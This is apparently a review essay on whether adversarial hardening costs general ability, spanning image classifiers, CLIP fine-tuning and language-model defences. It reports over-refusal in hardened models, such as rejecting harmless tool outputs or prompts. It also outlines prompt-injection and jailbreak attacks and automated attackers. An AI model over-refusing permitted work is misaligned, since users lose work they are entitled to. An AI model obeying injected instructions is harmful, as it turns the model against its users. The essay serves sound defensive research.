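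Finally, fixed pairs contain only existing responses. Training pushes a policy toward whatever scores highest, which may be responses unlike any in the test set. Transfer seems to matter at that stage. When Lin and colleagues trained policies with their two kinds of reward model, the policy whose reward model had transferred better won 13.9% of comparisons against GPT-4, and the other won 11.1%. Developers can bring the test closer to actual use by repeating it during policy training, with fresh pairs drawn from the policy's current responses and labelled by people or by a judge not used in the hardening.

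## The view that hardening costs general ability

On one view, hardened models should usually do worse on transfer tests, because accurate models rely partly on patterns that an attacker can disturb. Training a model to ignore those patterns makes it resistant but also removes information it used on ordinary inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this loss is unavoidable in a simple artificial task. Researchers have since measured losses in image and language models, though the proof does not cover the causes of some of them.

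### One strong feature and 900 weak ones

In the artificial task, a classifier must predict a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input contains one strong feature, which equals $y$ with probability $p = 0.95$ and $-y$ otherwise, and $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. Take $d = 900$ and $\eta = 0.1$. A single weak feature then has the right sign only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has mean $0.1y$ and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{900}$, or about 0.033, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero. The average therefore has the right sign with probability $\Phi(3)$, or 99.87%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

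Now suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.2. Shifting each weak feature by 0.2 against the label moves the mean of their average from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$. The probability that the average has the right sign falls to $\Phi(-3)$, or 0.13%, even though each shift is only a fifth of the feature's standard deviation. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.2 cannot change its sign.

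| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 900 weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature alone | 95% | 95% |

A cleverer combination of the features does not escape the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if the attacker can shift features by at least $2\eta$, any classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

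With $p = 0.95$, the bound is $19\delta$. A classifier with 96% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19%.

The 19% figure follows from how often the strong and weak features disagree. In 5% of clean inputs, the strong feature is wrong and the weak features are right. A classifier that is 99% accurate errs on only 1% of all inputs, so it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these cases. The attack reverses the weak features, which makes the 95% of inputs whose strong feature is right look exactly like those cases. The classifier again follows the strong feature at most a fifth of the time, so it gets at most a fifth of that 95% right, or 19% of all inputs. On the other 5%, both kinds of feature now point the wrong way.

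This argument does not depend on network size, the amount of data or the order of training. Joint retraining would meet the same limit, so the loss is a trade-off, not forgetting. Under slightly stronger assumptions about the weak features, Tsipras and colleagues also prove that ordinary training of a standard linear classifier gives over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives 95% on both.

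Their experiments on real images partly fit the theory. With few training examples, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, especially on handwritten digits, because the altered images served as extra data. As the training set grew, the hardened models fell behind the ordinary ones, and mixing unaltered images into each batch did not prevent the decline. On the digits, an ordinary linear classifier gave some weight to pixels only weakly related to the label, while a hardened one ignored them. Training on only the more informative pixels also produced a robust classifier, without any adversarial examples.

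The argument's weak point is its assumption that no classifier can be both accurate and robust. People appear to be both, and critics add that the classes in real image datasets may be far enough apart for a model to be both as well. Tsipras and colleagues answer that people score below models on some benchmarks. They also argue that a model may use fragile features even where a robust and accurate classifier exists, and that hardening it would then still lower its accuracy.

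The theorem also covers only the task on which the model trains. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) restates the argument in terms of shortcuts, which are correlations that hold in one environment and may break in another. Discouraging shortcuts often lowers accuracy in the original environment but should help when conditions change. Yet hardened image-text models often lose the least accuracy on data like their training data and the most elsewhere, which is the reverse of what the shortcut argument alone would predict.

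### Image-text models lose most outside the training set

CLIP is a widely used model that learned to match images with texts from over 400 million pairs. An image encoder and a text encoder each turn their input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training brings the embeddings of an image and its caption closer together. CLIP can then sort images into classes it was never specifically trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. To decide between cats and dogs, it compares the image's embedding with those of "This is a photo of a cat" and "This is a photo of a dog" and picks the closer text. Because CLIP can classify images from many unrelated datasets this way, it is well suited to measuring general ability.

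It is also very easy to attack. *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (Mao et al., 2022) introduced a defence called TeCoA, which later work uses as its starting point. TeCoA fine-tunes the image encoder on adversarial images, usually altered photographs from ImageNet, a labelled collection with 1,000 classes. It pulls each altered image towards the text for its correct class and away from the texts for other classes. Robust accuracy rose by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

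*Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a review of such defences, attributes the damage from standard adversarial training to broken alignment between images and texts. TeCoA includes this alignment in its loss, but only for the classes in its training set. Training changes the image encoder while the text encoder stays fixed, and nothing in the loss keeps a photograph from outside those classes, such as one of a particular model of car, near the text that names it.

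Researchers who re-ran TeCoA in 2026 found similar losses in clean accuracy. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports results on 15 datasets other than ImageNet. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, used 14, and Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, used 16, including ImageNet. The table gives average clean accuracy after hardening against changes of at most 1/255 of the pixel range. PMG-AFT penalizes the model when its predictions move away from those of the original CLIP. FARE drops the class labels and trains the model so that its embedding of an altered image matches the original model's embedding of the unaltered one.

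| Evaluation | Original CLIP | TeCoA | PMG-AFT | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* | 62.5% | 53.6% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Xing and colleagues | 62.0% | 51.4% | 54.3% | 59.5% |
| Cui and colleagues | 65.6% | 56.3% | 59.6% | 61.9% |

TeCoA lost between 9 and 11 points in all three. The loss grew with the strength of the attack. In tests by Cui and colleagues, TeCoA's clean accuracy fell to 49.2% at 2/255 and 37.5% at 4/255. Their own method, TRAG, limits changes to an image's embedding most strictly in the directions that matter for the meaning of texts. At 2/255, its clean accuracy was 59.6%, six points below the original CLIP, and its robust accuracy was 35.1%, compared with 0.35% for the original.

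The results on individual datasets are more revealing.

| Dataset (attack limit 2/255) | Original CLIP | TeCoA | TRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, used for hardening | 61.9% | 55.7% | 71.2% |
| CIFAR-100, small photographs | 62.6% | 40.8% | 62.3% |
| Food-101, dishes | 83.5% | 41.8% | 62.8% |
| Stanford Cars, car models | 58.6% | 25.3% | 45.3% |
| EuroSAT, satellite images | 43.7% | 19.6% | 22.8% |
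| Average of the 15 datasets other than ImageNet | 65.9% | 48.8% | 58.8% |

The 16-dataset average understates the damage because it includes ImageNet, where TRAG gained nine points. On the other datasets, it lost an average of seven. The ImageNet gain does not refute Tsipras and colleagues, because the original CLIP was not fine-tuned on ImageNet's labels, and a model fine-tuned on unaltered ImageNet photographs might have scored even higher than TRAG. But a trade-off on the training task cannot easily explain why recognition of dishes fell by 21 points while recognition of ImageNet's classes improved.

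Part of the loss comes from narrow fine-tuning, even when it isn't adversarial. As a control, *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which introduced PMG-AFT, included fine-tuning on unaltered images from TinyImageNet, a smaller labelled set. This generally lowered zero-shot accuracy too. TeCoA on the same dataset lowered average clean accuracy by 12.99%, while PMG-AFT's average was slightly higher than that of the model fine-tuned on unaltered images.

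An experiment by Xing and colleagues gives clearer evidence of forgetting. They replaced ImageNet with a million image-text pairs from the web, to stay close to CLIP's original training, and average clean accuracy was 54.3%. Adding a penalty on how far the embeddings of altered images moved raised it to 57.5%, while robust accuracy under a strong attack barely changed, from 34.9% to 35.0%. The penalty therefore recovered about 3 of the nearly 8 points that the model had lost, and the model did not need to lose those 3 points to be robust. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a method that involves no training. The method's average robust accuracy was 48.4%, against 48.2% for TeCoA. The method and its variants kept clean accuracy at 64% to 67%, while the adversarially fine-tuned models ended between 49% and 56%.

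Other results look like a real trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. When Cui and colleagues increased the weight of TRAG's penalty, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. In the comparison by Xing and colleagues, FARE kept the most clean accuracy of any hardened model but had the lowest robust accuracy, averaging 22.1% compared with TeCoA's 33.0%. FARE also reduced performance outside classification. In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, the model's top-ranked caption was correct for 86.0% of images before FARE and 78.3% after.

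Xing and colleagues tested PMG-AFT on ImageNet and on photographs of its classes from other sources. Clean accuracy rose from 59.8% to 61.7% on ImageNet but fell from 29.7% to 12.3% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. The researchers infer that the model had in some way memorised ImageNet. But the accuracy of their own model, which was hardened on web images, fell almost as far on ImageNet-A, to 13.3%, so memorising ImageNet cannot be the main cause of that drop. Classifying difficult photographs may depend more on fragile features, as Tsipras and colleagues would predict, or ordinary fine-tuning may reduce accuracy on them just as much. A control fine-tuned on the same images, unaltered, would help to decide between these explanations.

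### Adversarial training can speed up forgetting

In the CLIP experiments, a model is hardened only once. In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, Mi, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on a sequence of tasks, each with new classes from CIFAR-10, and compared ordinary training with adversarial training on every task. Most of their models replayed earlier images from a store of either 200 or 5,120. Adversarial training altered both new and stored images. In the results below, the model had to choose among all the classes without knowing which task an image came from. Forgetting is the average fall in clean accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

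| Training | Clean accuracy, ordinary | Clean accuracy, adversarial | Forgetting, ordinary | Forgetting, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes together | 91.8% | 79.3% | none | none |
| In sequence, 5,120 stored images | 83.3% | 61.9% | 15.4 | 37.7 |
| In sequence, 200 stored images | 48.8% | 28.2% | 60.0 | 80.6 |
| In sequence, no stored images | 19.7% | 19.3% | 96.4 | 91.9 |

The 12.5-point difference between the models that saw all the classes together is a trade-off. With 5,120 stored images, adversarial training led to a 21.5-point drop. Roughly nine of those points go beyond the trade-off, although the subtraction is approximate because the two effects may interact. Forgetting also more than doubled, which makes this result the most direct evidence that adversarial training can cause forgetting in the strict sense. Without stored images, forgetting was already nearly complete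 under ordinary training, so adversarial training could do little to speed it up.

Mi and colleagues explain the effect through the gradient of the loss. A classifier gives each class $k$ a score $h_k$ and converts the scores into probabilities $f_k$. For an image whose correct class is $y$, the slopes of the usual loss are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_k} = f_k \;\; (k \neq y), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_y} = f_y - 1 .$$

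A training step lowers the score of each wrong class in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the model learned cats earlier and is now learning trucks. An unaltered truck image might get a cat probability of 0.05, which an attack raises to 0.40. The step then lowers the cat score eight times as much. Over thousands of truck images, these steps make the model less likely to answer "cat", even for cats.

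The same arithmetic helps preserve the old task when the model trains on a stored picture of a cat. If the attack lowers the cat probability from 0.9 to 0.5, the upward push on the cat score grows from 0.1 to 0.5. Consistent with this, Mi and colleagues found that attacking only the stored images reduced forgetting of clean data, while attacking all the images increased it. The effect was much smaller when the model was given each image's task and didn't have to choose between old and new classes. In that setting, forgetting rose from 0.7 to 2.6 points with the larger store.

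### Learning what an attack looks like

In an indirect prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or database record that a tool-using language model reads while working on a user's request. The model should ignore the hidden instruction and complete the user's task. A model that refused everything would stop the attack but leave the work undone, so developers also measure benign utility, the share of tasks the model completes when no attack is present.

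*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways of hardening a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The full method, RETA, first trains an attacker and rewards it for finding varied strategies. It then trains the defender by reinforcement learning, with rewards for rejecting the injected task, finishing the user's task and reasoning about whether each action serves the user's request. The table compares RETA with partial versions of it and with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations of safe behaviour. The fixed attacks use templates that the defender did not see in training, and the adaptive attack rewrites its text in response to the defence.

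| Model | Benign utility | Success of fixed attacks | Success of an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 61.9% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed attacks only | 44.3% | 26.0% | 50.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.5% | 19.6% | 40.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with reasoning | 54.6% | 4.2% | 27.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, varied attacks | 55.7% | 4.2% | 17.5% |
| Full RETA | 60.8% | 2.9% | 7.5% |

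Reinforcement learning against fixed attacks alone reduced completed tasks from 60 to 43 out of 97. The drop exceeds the 95% margin of sampling error, which is about 14 percentage points even in an unpaired comparison. This is strong evidence that hardening can make a model less useful, but it does not fit Tsipras and colleagues' argument. If robustness itself caused the loss, the most resistant model should have lost the most. Instead, among the five hardened models, benign utility rises as attacks succeed less often.

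A better explanation is that the model learns surface cues. The intended rule is to reject instructions that are not part of the user's task. Suppose every attack in the training data contains an urgent command, and no harmless text does. A model can then reach zero training error by rejecting urgent commands, regardless of what the user asked for. The loss is the same for both rules, so the training data don't favor the intended one.

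The shortcut causes two kinds of error. An attacker can avoid it by rewording the command as a statement, and a harmless message from a colleague that contains an urgent command will trigger it. The second error is more likely in tasks that involve several messages. If the model wrongly rejects 10% of harmless messages and a task needs three of them, the chance of at least one wrong rejection is $1 - 0.9^3$, or 27%. A modest error rate for each message could produce a loss about as large as the fall from 60 to 43 tasks.

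This mechanism differs from the one in the artificial task, where hardening makes a classifier give up features that really do predict the label. With surface cues, hardening teaches the model to rely on a feature that predicts the label only in the training data, much as Liu and colleagues' inoculated models exploited quirks of their challenge sets.

A pilot experiment by He and colleagues supports the explanation. They used an automated attacker to generate more training examples, but it ended up producing variations of two templates. Supervised fine-tuning on the enlarged set made the model more resistant to attacks like those in training. However, the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and benign utility fell to the 49.5% in the table. The extra examples did not help because they shared the same cues.

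He and colleagues also read through tasks that still failed after full training. On clean inputs, the model sometimes rejected harmless tool outputs, left out required details or stopped too early. These failures are over-refusal, in which the model treats useful data as suspect. They do not establish why the version that fell to 44.3% did so, since it may also have forgotten some of its skill with tools. Removing the suspicious-looking phrases from the same tasks would help distinguish the explanations, because performance should recover if the model was only over-refusing, but not if it had forgotten how to use the tools.

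Prompt-injection defences do not typically cause losses this large. He et al. tested seven defences designed by other groups. On the Qwen model, benign utility ranged from 54.6% to 64.9%, with three of the seven above the undefended 61.9%. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, all seven scored 2 to 6 points below the undefended 48.5%. Each of these drops amounts to six tasks or fewer, well within the sampling error. All seven are also compared with the same undefended baseline, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. MetaSecAlign, the only defence that fine-tunes the model, completed three more tasks than the undefended Qwen model and two fewer than the undefended Llama model.

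A defence can also reduce usefulness without changing the model. PromptGuard, for example, is a separate classifier that screens each tool output before the model reads it. When the tool outputs contained fixed attacks, the Qwen model completed 25.5% of users' tasks with PromptGuard and 44.5% without it. Blocking a whole output because it contains an injected instruction may also remove data that the user's task needs.

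## The view that hardening can spare general ability

Hardened models have often lost accuracy, but the size of the loss varies so much between methods that robustness itself may not be the cause. On this view, a model can be both robust and generally capable, and the loss comes from poor training methods, too little data or badly chosen examples. The first argument for this view was a mathematical reply to Tsipras and colleagues. Most of the evidence now comes from language models that resist attacks with little measured loss in other abilities.

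### Classes farther apart than the attack can reach

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, questioned whether classes of real images overlap as they do in the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues. They call data $r$-separated if any two images from different classes differ by at least $2r$ at some pixel. They prove that, for such data, some classifier is perfectly accurate even if an attacker can change every pixel by up to $r$.

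The proof builds the classifier directly. Let $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ be the set of all possible images of class $i$, and let the classifier choose the class whose set is nearest to the input. An unaltered image of class $y$ is at distance 0 from its own set and at least $2r$ from every other set. If the attack moves it by at most $r$, to $x'$, then

$$\text{dist}(x',\mathcal{X}^{(y)}) \le r, \qquad \text{dist}(x',\mathcal{X}^{(j)}) \ge 2r - r = r \quad (j \ne y).$$

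The correct class is still the nearest, apart from a possible tie when the attacker uses the full distance $r$.

Yang and colleagues then measured the smallest distance between training images of different classes in four datasets, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance between classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
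| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN, house numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet, photographs | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The theorem needs a ratio of at least 2. All four datasets exceed it, although SVHN and Restricted ImageNet do so only when a few duplicates and very noisy images are excluded. Test images are also far from training images of other classes. Yang and colleagues conclude that current training methods cause the trade-off in image classification and that it is not intrinsic.

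However, these measurements come from finite samples, and samples from the artificial task would pass the same test. If we draw 50,000 inputs from the version with 900 weak features, the closest two from different classes should be about 3 apart, roughly 16 times the attack limit of 0.2. With so many features, two random inputs almost always differ widely in at least one of them. Yet accuracy and robustness provably conflict in that task. A well-separated sample guarantees that some classifier can handle those images under attack, but that classifier may fail on new ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish separation for the whole distribution. They still expect high accuracy and robustness on the test sets because, they argue, close pairs are too rare to appear in them.

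Their training results show the same gap between seen and unseen images. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a network was both accurate and robust on its training images, classifying 99.8% correctly when they were unaltered and 93.5% under attack. On test images, the figures were only 83.5% and 43.5%. An ordinary network classified 93.8% of unaltered test images correctly and 0% under attack.

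If hardened networks lose clean accuracy because they generalise poorly, methods that improve generalisation should reduce the drop. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, together with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises changes in the model's output near each image. On SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. The gap in clean accuracy between the hardened network and an ordinary one otherwise trained the same way shrank from 4.0 to 2.6 points. On CIFAR-10, it shrank only from 8.3 to 7.4 points. Part of the drop was clearly avoidable, since both kinds of accuracy rose together, but most of the CIFAR-10 gap remained.

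*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the problem to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data. If too little data is the cause, more should narrow the gap between hardened and ordinary models, but in experiments by Tsipras and colleagues, the hardened models fell behind as the training set grew.

### Robust models on new tasks

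Hardening can also help a model learn other tasks. In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary and robust classifiers on ImageNet. They then adapted each classifier to 12 other datasets, both by training only a new final layer and by fine-tuning the whole network. The table gives accuracy on five of the datasets and the average over all 12.

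| Dataset | New final layer, ordinary | New final layer, robust | Whole network, ordinary | Whole network, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Average of 12 | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

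The robust models transferred better despite their lower accuracy on ImageNet. In one network design, strong adversarial training lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised CIFAR-10 transfer accuracy from 96.1% to 97.3%. Salman and colleagues suggest that accuracy and robustness each help transfer. Among models hardened to the same degree, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better.

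The two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of the average gain with a new final layer, and the gain on the other ten averages 2.7 points. Salman and colleagues also chose the best degree of robustness for each dataset, using separate training runs for the choice and the final measurement. Strong hardening worked best on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while attack limits about ten times smaller worked best on most of the others. A developer whose model must withstand a particular attack cannot adjust the strength of the defence to suit each later task.

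These results can be reconciled with the experiments on CLIP, in which hardened models lost the most accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. Salman and colleagues gave each model labelled examples from the new task, while CLIP had to classify images without any. Hardening could preserve useful image features but break their alignment with text, in which case training a new final layer would recover the accuracy lost in zero-shot classification. The robust ImageNet models were also hardened from the start, so their success is stronger evidence that robust features are useful than that adversarial fine-tuning is safe.

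*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) shows, in a simplified mathematical model, that a robust network can stay robust after its final layer is trained on unaltered examples from a new task. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) pursues the more ambitious goal of hardening a released image encoder once for many later tasks without reducing clean accuracy.

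### A jailbreak defence that kept answering harmless requests

In language models, the most visible side effect of hardening is often over-refusal. Multi-turn jailbreaks make over-refusal especially hard to avoid because they spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write an assessment of the conversation before every reply. The model lists signs of manipulation, such as a false claim of authority, and scores how plausible a harmless and a harmful interpretation each are. It then rates the risk from 1 to 5 and decides whether to answer, answer cautiously or refuse.

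The training data combined 4,000 attack conversations with 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 harmless ones about sensitive topics. The model first learned to imitate annotated examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for accurate assessments and suitable replies, with all three kinds of conversation in every batch. When the model should have answered, a flat refusal received the same penalty as a harmful reply.

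The table compares TRACE with other defences on the same Llama model. Attack success is the average over seven multi-turn attacks. PHTest and XSTest contain harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and their scores are the share of these prompts that the model answered fully.

| Model | Attack success | PHTest answered | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 74.9% | 93.2% | 92.8% |
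| X-Guard | 44.4% | 83.3% | 91.6% |
| Red-Queen-Guard | 37.5% | 71.1% | 86.4% |
| STAIR | 31.4% | 44.1% | 62.0% |
| TRACE, imitation only | 29.0% | 85.8% | 94.4% |
| TRACE, full training | 14.5% | 93.0% | 93.6% |

Full TRACE answered about four fewer of the 2,077 PHTest prompts than the undefended model and two more of the 250 XSTest prompts. The unpaired 95% margins on these differences are about 1.5 percentage points for PHTest and 4.4 for XSTest, so the results rule out a large increase in over-refusal but not an increase of about one point. The harmless training prompts came from a third collection, OR-Bench, so memorising the test prompts can't explain these results.

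STAIR also reasons before it answers, but it was trained on preferences over reasoning about safety. It refused or only partly answered more than half of the PHTest prompts, although attacks succeeded against it twice as often as against TRACE. If resistance to attacks caused over-refusal, TRACE should have refused more than STAIR. The two defences differ in both training data and method, so the comparison doesn't identify what made the difference. One possibility is the use of sensitive but harmless conversations in training. In the last two rows, compliance on PHTest rose by seven points during reinforcement learning, when these conversations became part of every batch, and attack success halved at the same time.

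Miah and colleagues also tested general capability before and after the full training.

| Benchmark | Undefended | TRACE | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, science questions | 81.1% | 80.6% | −0.5 |
| BBH, varied reasoning | 61.5% | 68.2% | +6.7 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 81.1% | 79.6% | −1.5 |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 80.0% | 78.1% | −1.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, professional knowledge | 43.8% | 43.5% | −0.3 |

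The mean rose by half a point because the gain on BBH outweighed four losses. Practice in writing out reasoning may have produced that gain, but the model could also reason on MMLU-Pro, and its score there did not improve. The 1.9-point loss on HellaSwag is probably real if the researchers used the full standard test, which has about 10,000 questions and therefore an unpaired margin of error of about 1.1 points. Overall, the results are better evidence for small losses than for no losses.

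### Are AdvChain's small losses only noise?

In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025) hardened models that reason at length before answering. Ordinary safety training uses examples of flawless reasoning, so such models get no practice in recovering from errors. AdvChain trains them to recover, using 1,000 examples. In 800 of these, the reasoning starts to justify a harmful request, but is then corrected and ends in a refusal. In the other 200, it starts to reject a harmless request, but is then corrected and ends in a helpful answer.

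On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, attack success fell from 51.0% to 4.5% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and from 24.0% to 4.0% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Unnecessary refusals on XSTest rose only slightly, from 16.8% to 18.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 10.8% to 12.5% for Qwen3. STAR-1, which trained the same two models on 1,000 examples of flawless safety reasoning, raised unnecessary refusals to 42.0% and 26.8%. The comparison is useful because AdvChain took its harmful prompts from the STAR-1 data. AdvChain's lower refusal rate may come from the corrections, the 200 harmless requests or both.

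Zhu and colleagues describe reasoning ability as preserved, but five of the six scores fell.

| Model and benchmark | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, MATH-500 | 92.80% | 93.40% | +0.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME 2024 | 51.30% | 49.33% | −1.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, LiveCodeBench | 37.60% | 36.50% | −1.10 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 97.00% | 96.20% | −0.80 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 71.35% | 69.50% | −1.85 |
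| Qwen3-4B, LiveCodeBench | 53.03% | 52.40% | −0.63 |

None of these changes is convincing on its own. The Qwen3 model's drop on MATH-500 is four problems out of 500, or 0.8 points, while the unpaired margin of error is about 2.2 points. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one problem in a single run is worth 3.3 points, more than the two-point drop. The scores must therefore be averages over repeated runs, but the results don't include the number of runs or any error bars. For LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the unpaired margin would be about 4 points even with 1,000 problems.

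The scores suggest a loss more strongly together than individually. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least five of six would fall about 11% of the time. With TRACE's five benchmarks included, nine of 11 scores fell, and at least that many would fall by chance about 3% of the time. The 3% figure overstates the evidence because scores from the same model are not independent. Still, the six AdvChain scores fell by an average of 1.0 point, and TRACE's four losses also averaged 1.0 point. A loss of about that size is more plausible than no loss, and it is small compared with the reduction in successful attacks.

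### Why the 21-model audit doesn't settle the question

If safety required over-refusal, models that refuse more harmless requests should comply with fewer harmful ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, looked for this pattern in 21 open-weight language models. They found essentially no linear relationship between over-refusal and harmful compliance (correlation −0.032, $p$ = 0.89).

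Some models were safe on OR-Bench without refusing many harmless prompts. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless prompts and complied unsafely with 0.16% of harmful ones. Llama-3-8B had a similarly low rate of harmful compliance, 0.30%, but refused 11.12% of harmless prompts. Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter model from India, refused 40.70% of harmless prompts and complied unsafely with 11.70% of harmful ones.

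The correlation does not show what hardening does to any one of these models, because the audit did not compare any model before and after hardening. If hardening raised over-refusal by five points in every model and lowered harmful compliance by ten, every developer would face a trade-off. Yet the correlation across models would stay the same, because adding a constant to every value does not change a correlation. The models also differ in size, pretraining and later training, any of which could hide a trade-off.

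The near-zero figure also depends heavily on Airavata. Across the 22 models in the paper's table of individual results, the correlation based on OR-Bench scores is −0.02. Without Airavata, it is −0.38. With so few models, even that value is compatible with no relationship, but it no longer suggests that the two measures are independent. Harmful compliance was also hard to measure. Two judges agreed almost perfectly on over-refusal rates ($r = 0.990$) but much less on harmful compliance ($r = 0.356$), and noisy measurement tends to pull a correlation towards zero.

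### What developers report about their own models

Developers of widely used models now apply adversarial training. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how the company hardened Gemini 2.5 against instructions hidden in emails and other data. Automated attackers produced thousands of successful injections. The researchers obtained correct responses by adding a warning about private information to the model's prompt and keeping the replies that ignored the injection and completed the user's request. They then trained Gemini on those replies, in addition to using reinforcement learning. Because the replies were Gemini's own, the training stayed close to the model's normal behaviour, which the researchers hoped would limit loss of quality.

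The defence worked much better against some attacks than others. In tests with the calendar tool, which was not part of the adversarial training, an adaptive attack that builds strings of random-looking text succeeded in 98.6% of attempts against Gemini 2.0 and in none against Gemini 2.5. Another adaptive attack, which rewrites its instructions in ordinary language, succeeded in 100% of attempts against Gemini 2.0 and 94.6% against Gemini 2.5.

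As a capability check alongside these results, the researchers report that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1392 on LMArena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. They say this matched other top models and conclude that the training caused no unacceptable trade-offs. But they do not compare it with a version of Gemini 2.5 that lacked the adversarial training, so the score shows that a hardened model can be competitive, but not whether it would have scored higher without the defence. Comparing Gemini 2.5 with Gemini 2.0 doesn't help, because the newer model was more capable for other reasons.

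In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained an automated attacker against several defending models that were learning at the same time. The attacker earned a reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders, as in RETA, earned one for both resisting the attack and completing the user's original task. OpenAI used the resulting attacker to help train GPT-5.6, which it describes as its most robust model yet against prompt injection. Comparing GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 could not establish whether this training reduced general ability, because successive models usually differ in many other ways.

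An OpenAI experiment on a single model provides a more informative check. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow higher-priority instructions, such as a developer's, when a user or tool output contradicts them. An attacking model generated new conflicts throughout training, and the researchers mixed in a small number of ordinary tasks to protect general capability. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The table shows five of their other checks.

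| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | After hardening |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| TensorTrust, harmless requests handled correctly | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Guo and colleagues call the regression minimal, but that description fits the first three rows better than the last two. The chat comparison used private questions representative of ChatGPT conversations. If it included more than about 660 questions, the five-point drop exceeds the unpaired margin of error. The preference score, which measures response style, fell by six points. Science and mathematics scores showed no loss, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both drops.

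These declines may have come from the tasks used for hardening rather than from the robustness it produced. The tasks were deliberately simple, and short programs graded the responses by checking for things such as a required word or a secret password. The programs did not reward clear or pleasant writing, so the model could get worse at it without losing reward on those tasks. A control model trained on the same tasks without the attacks would show how much of the decline came from the adversarial examples.

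## Does learning to resist a new attack undo resistance to earlier ones?

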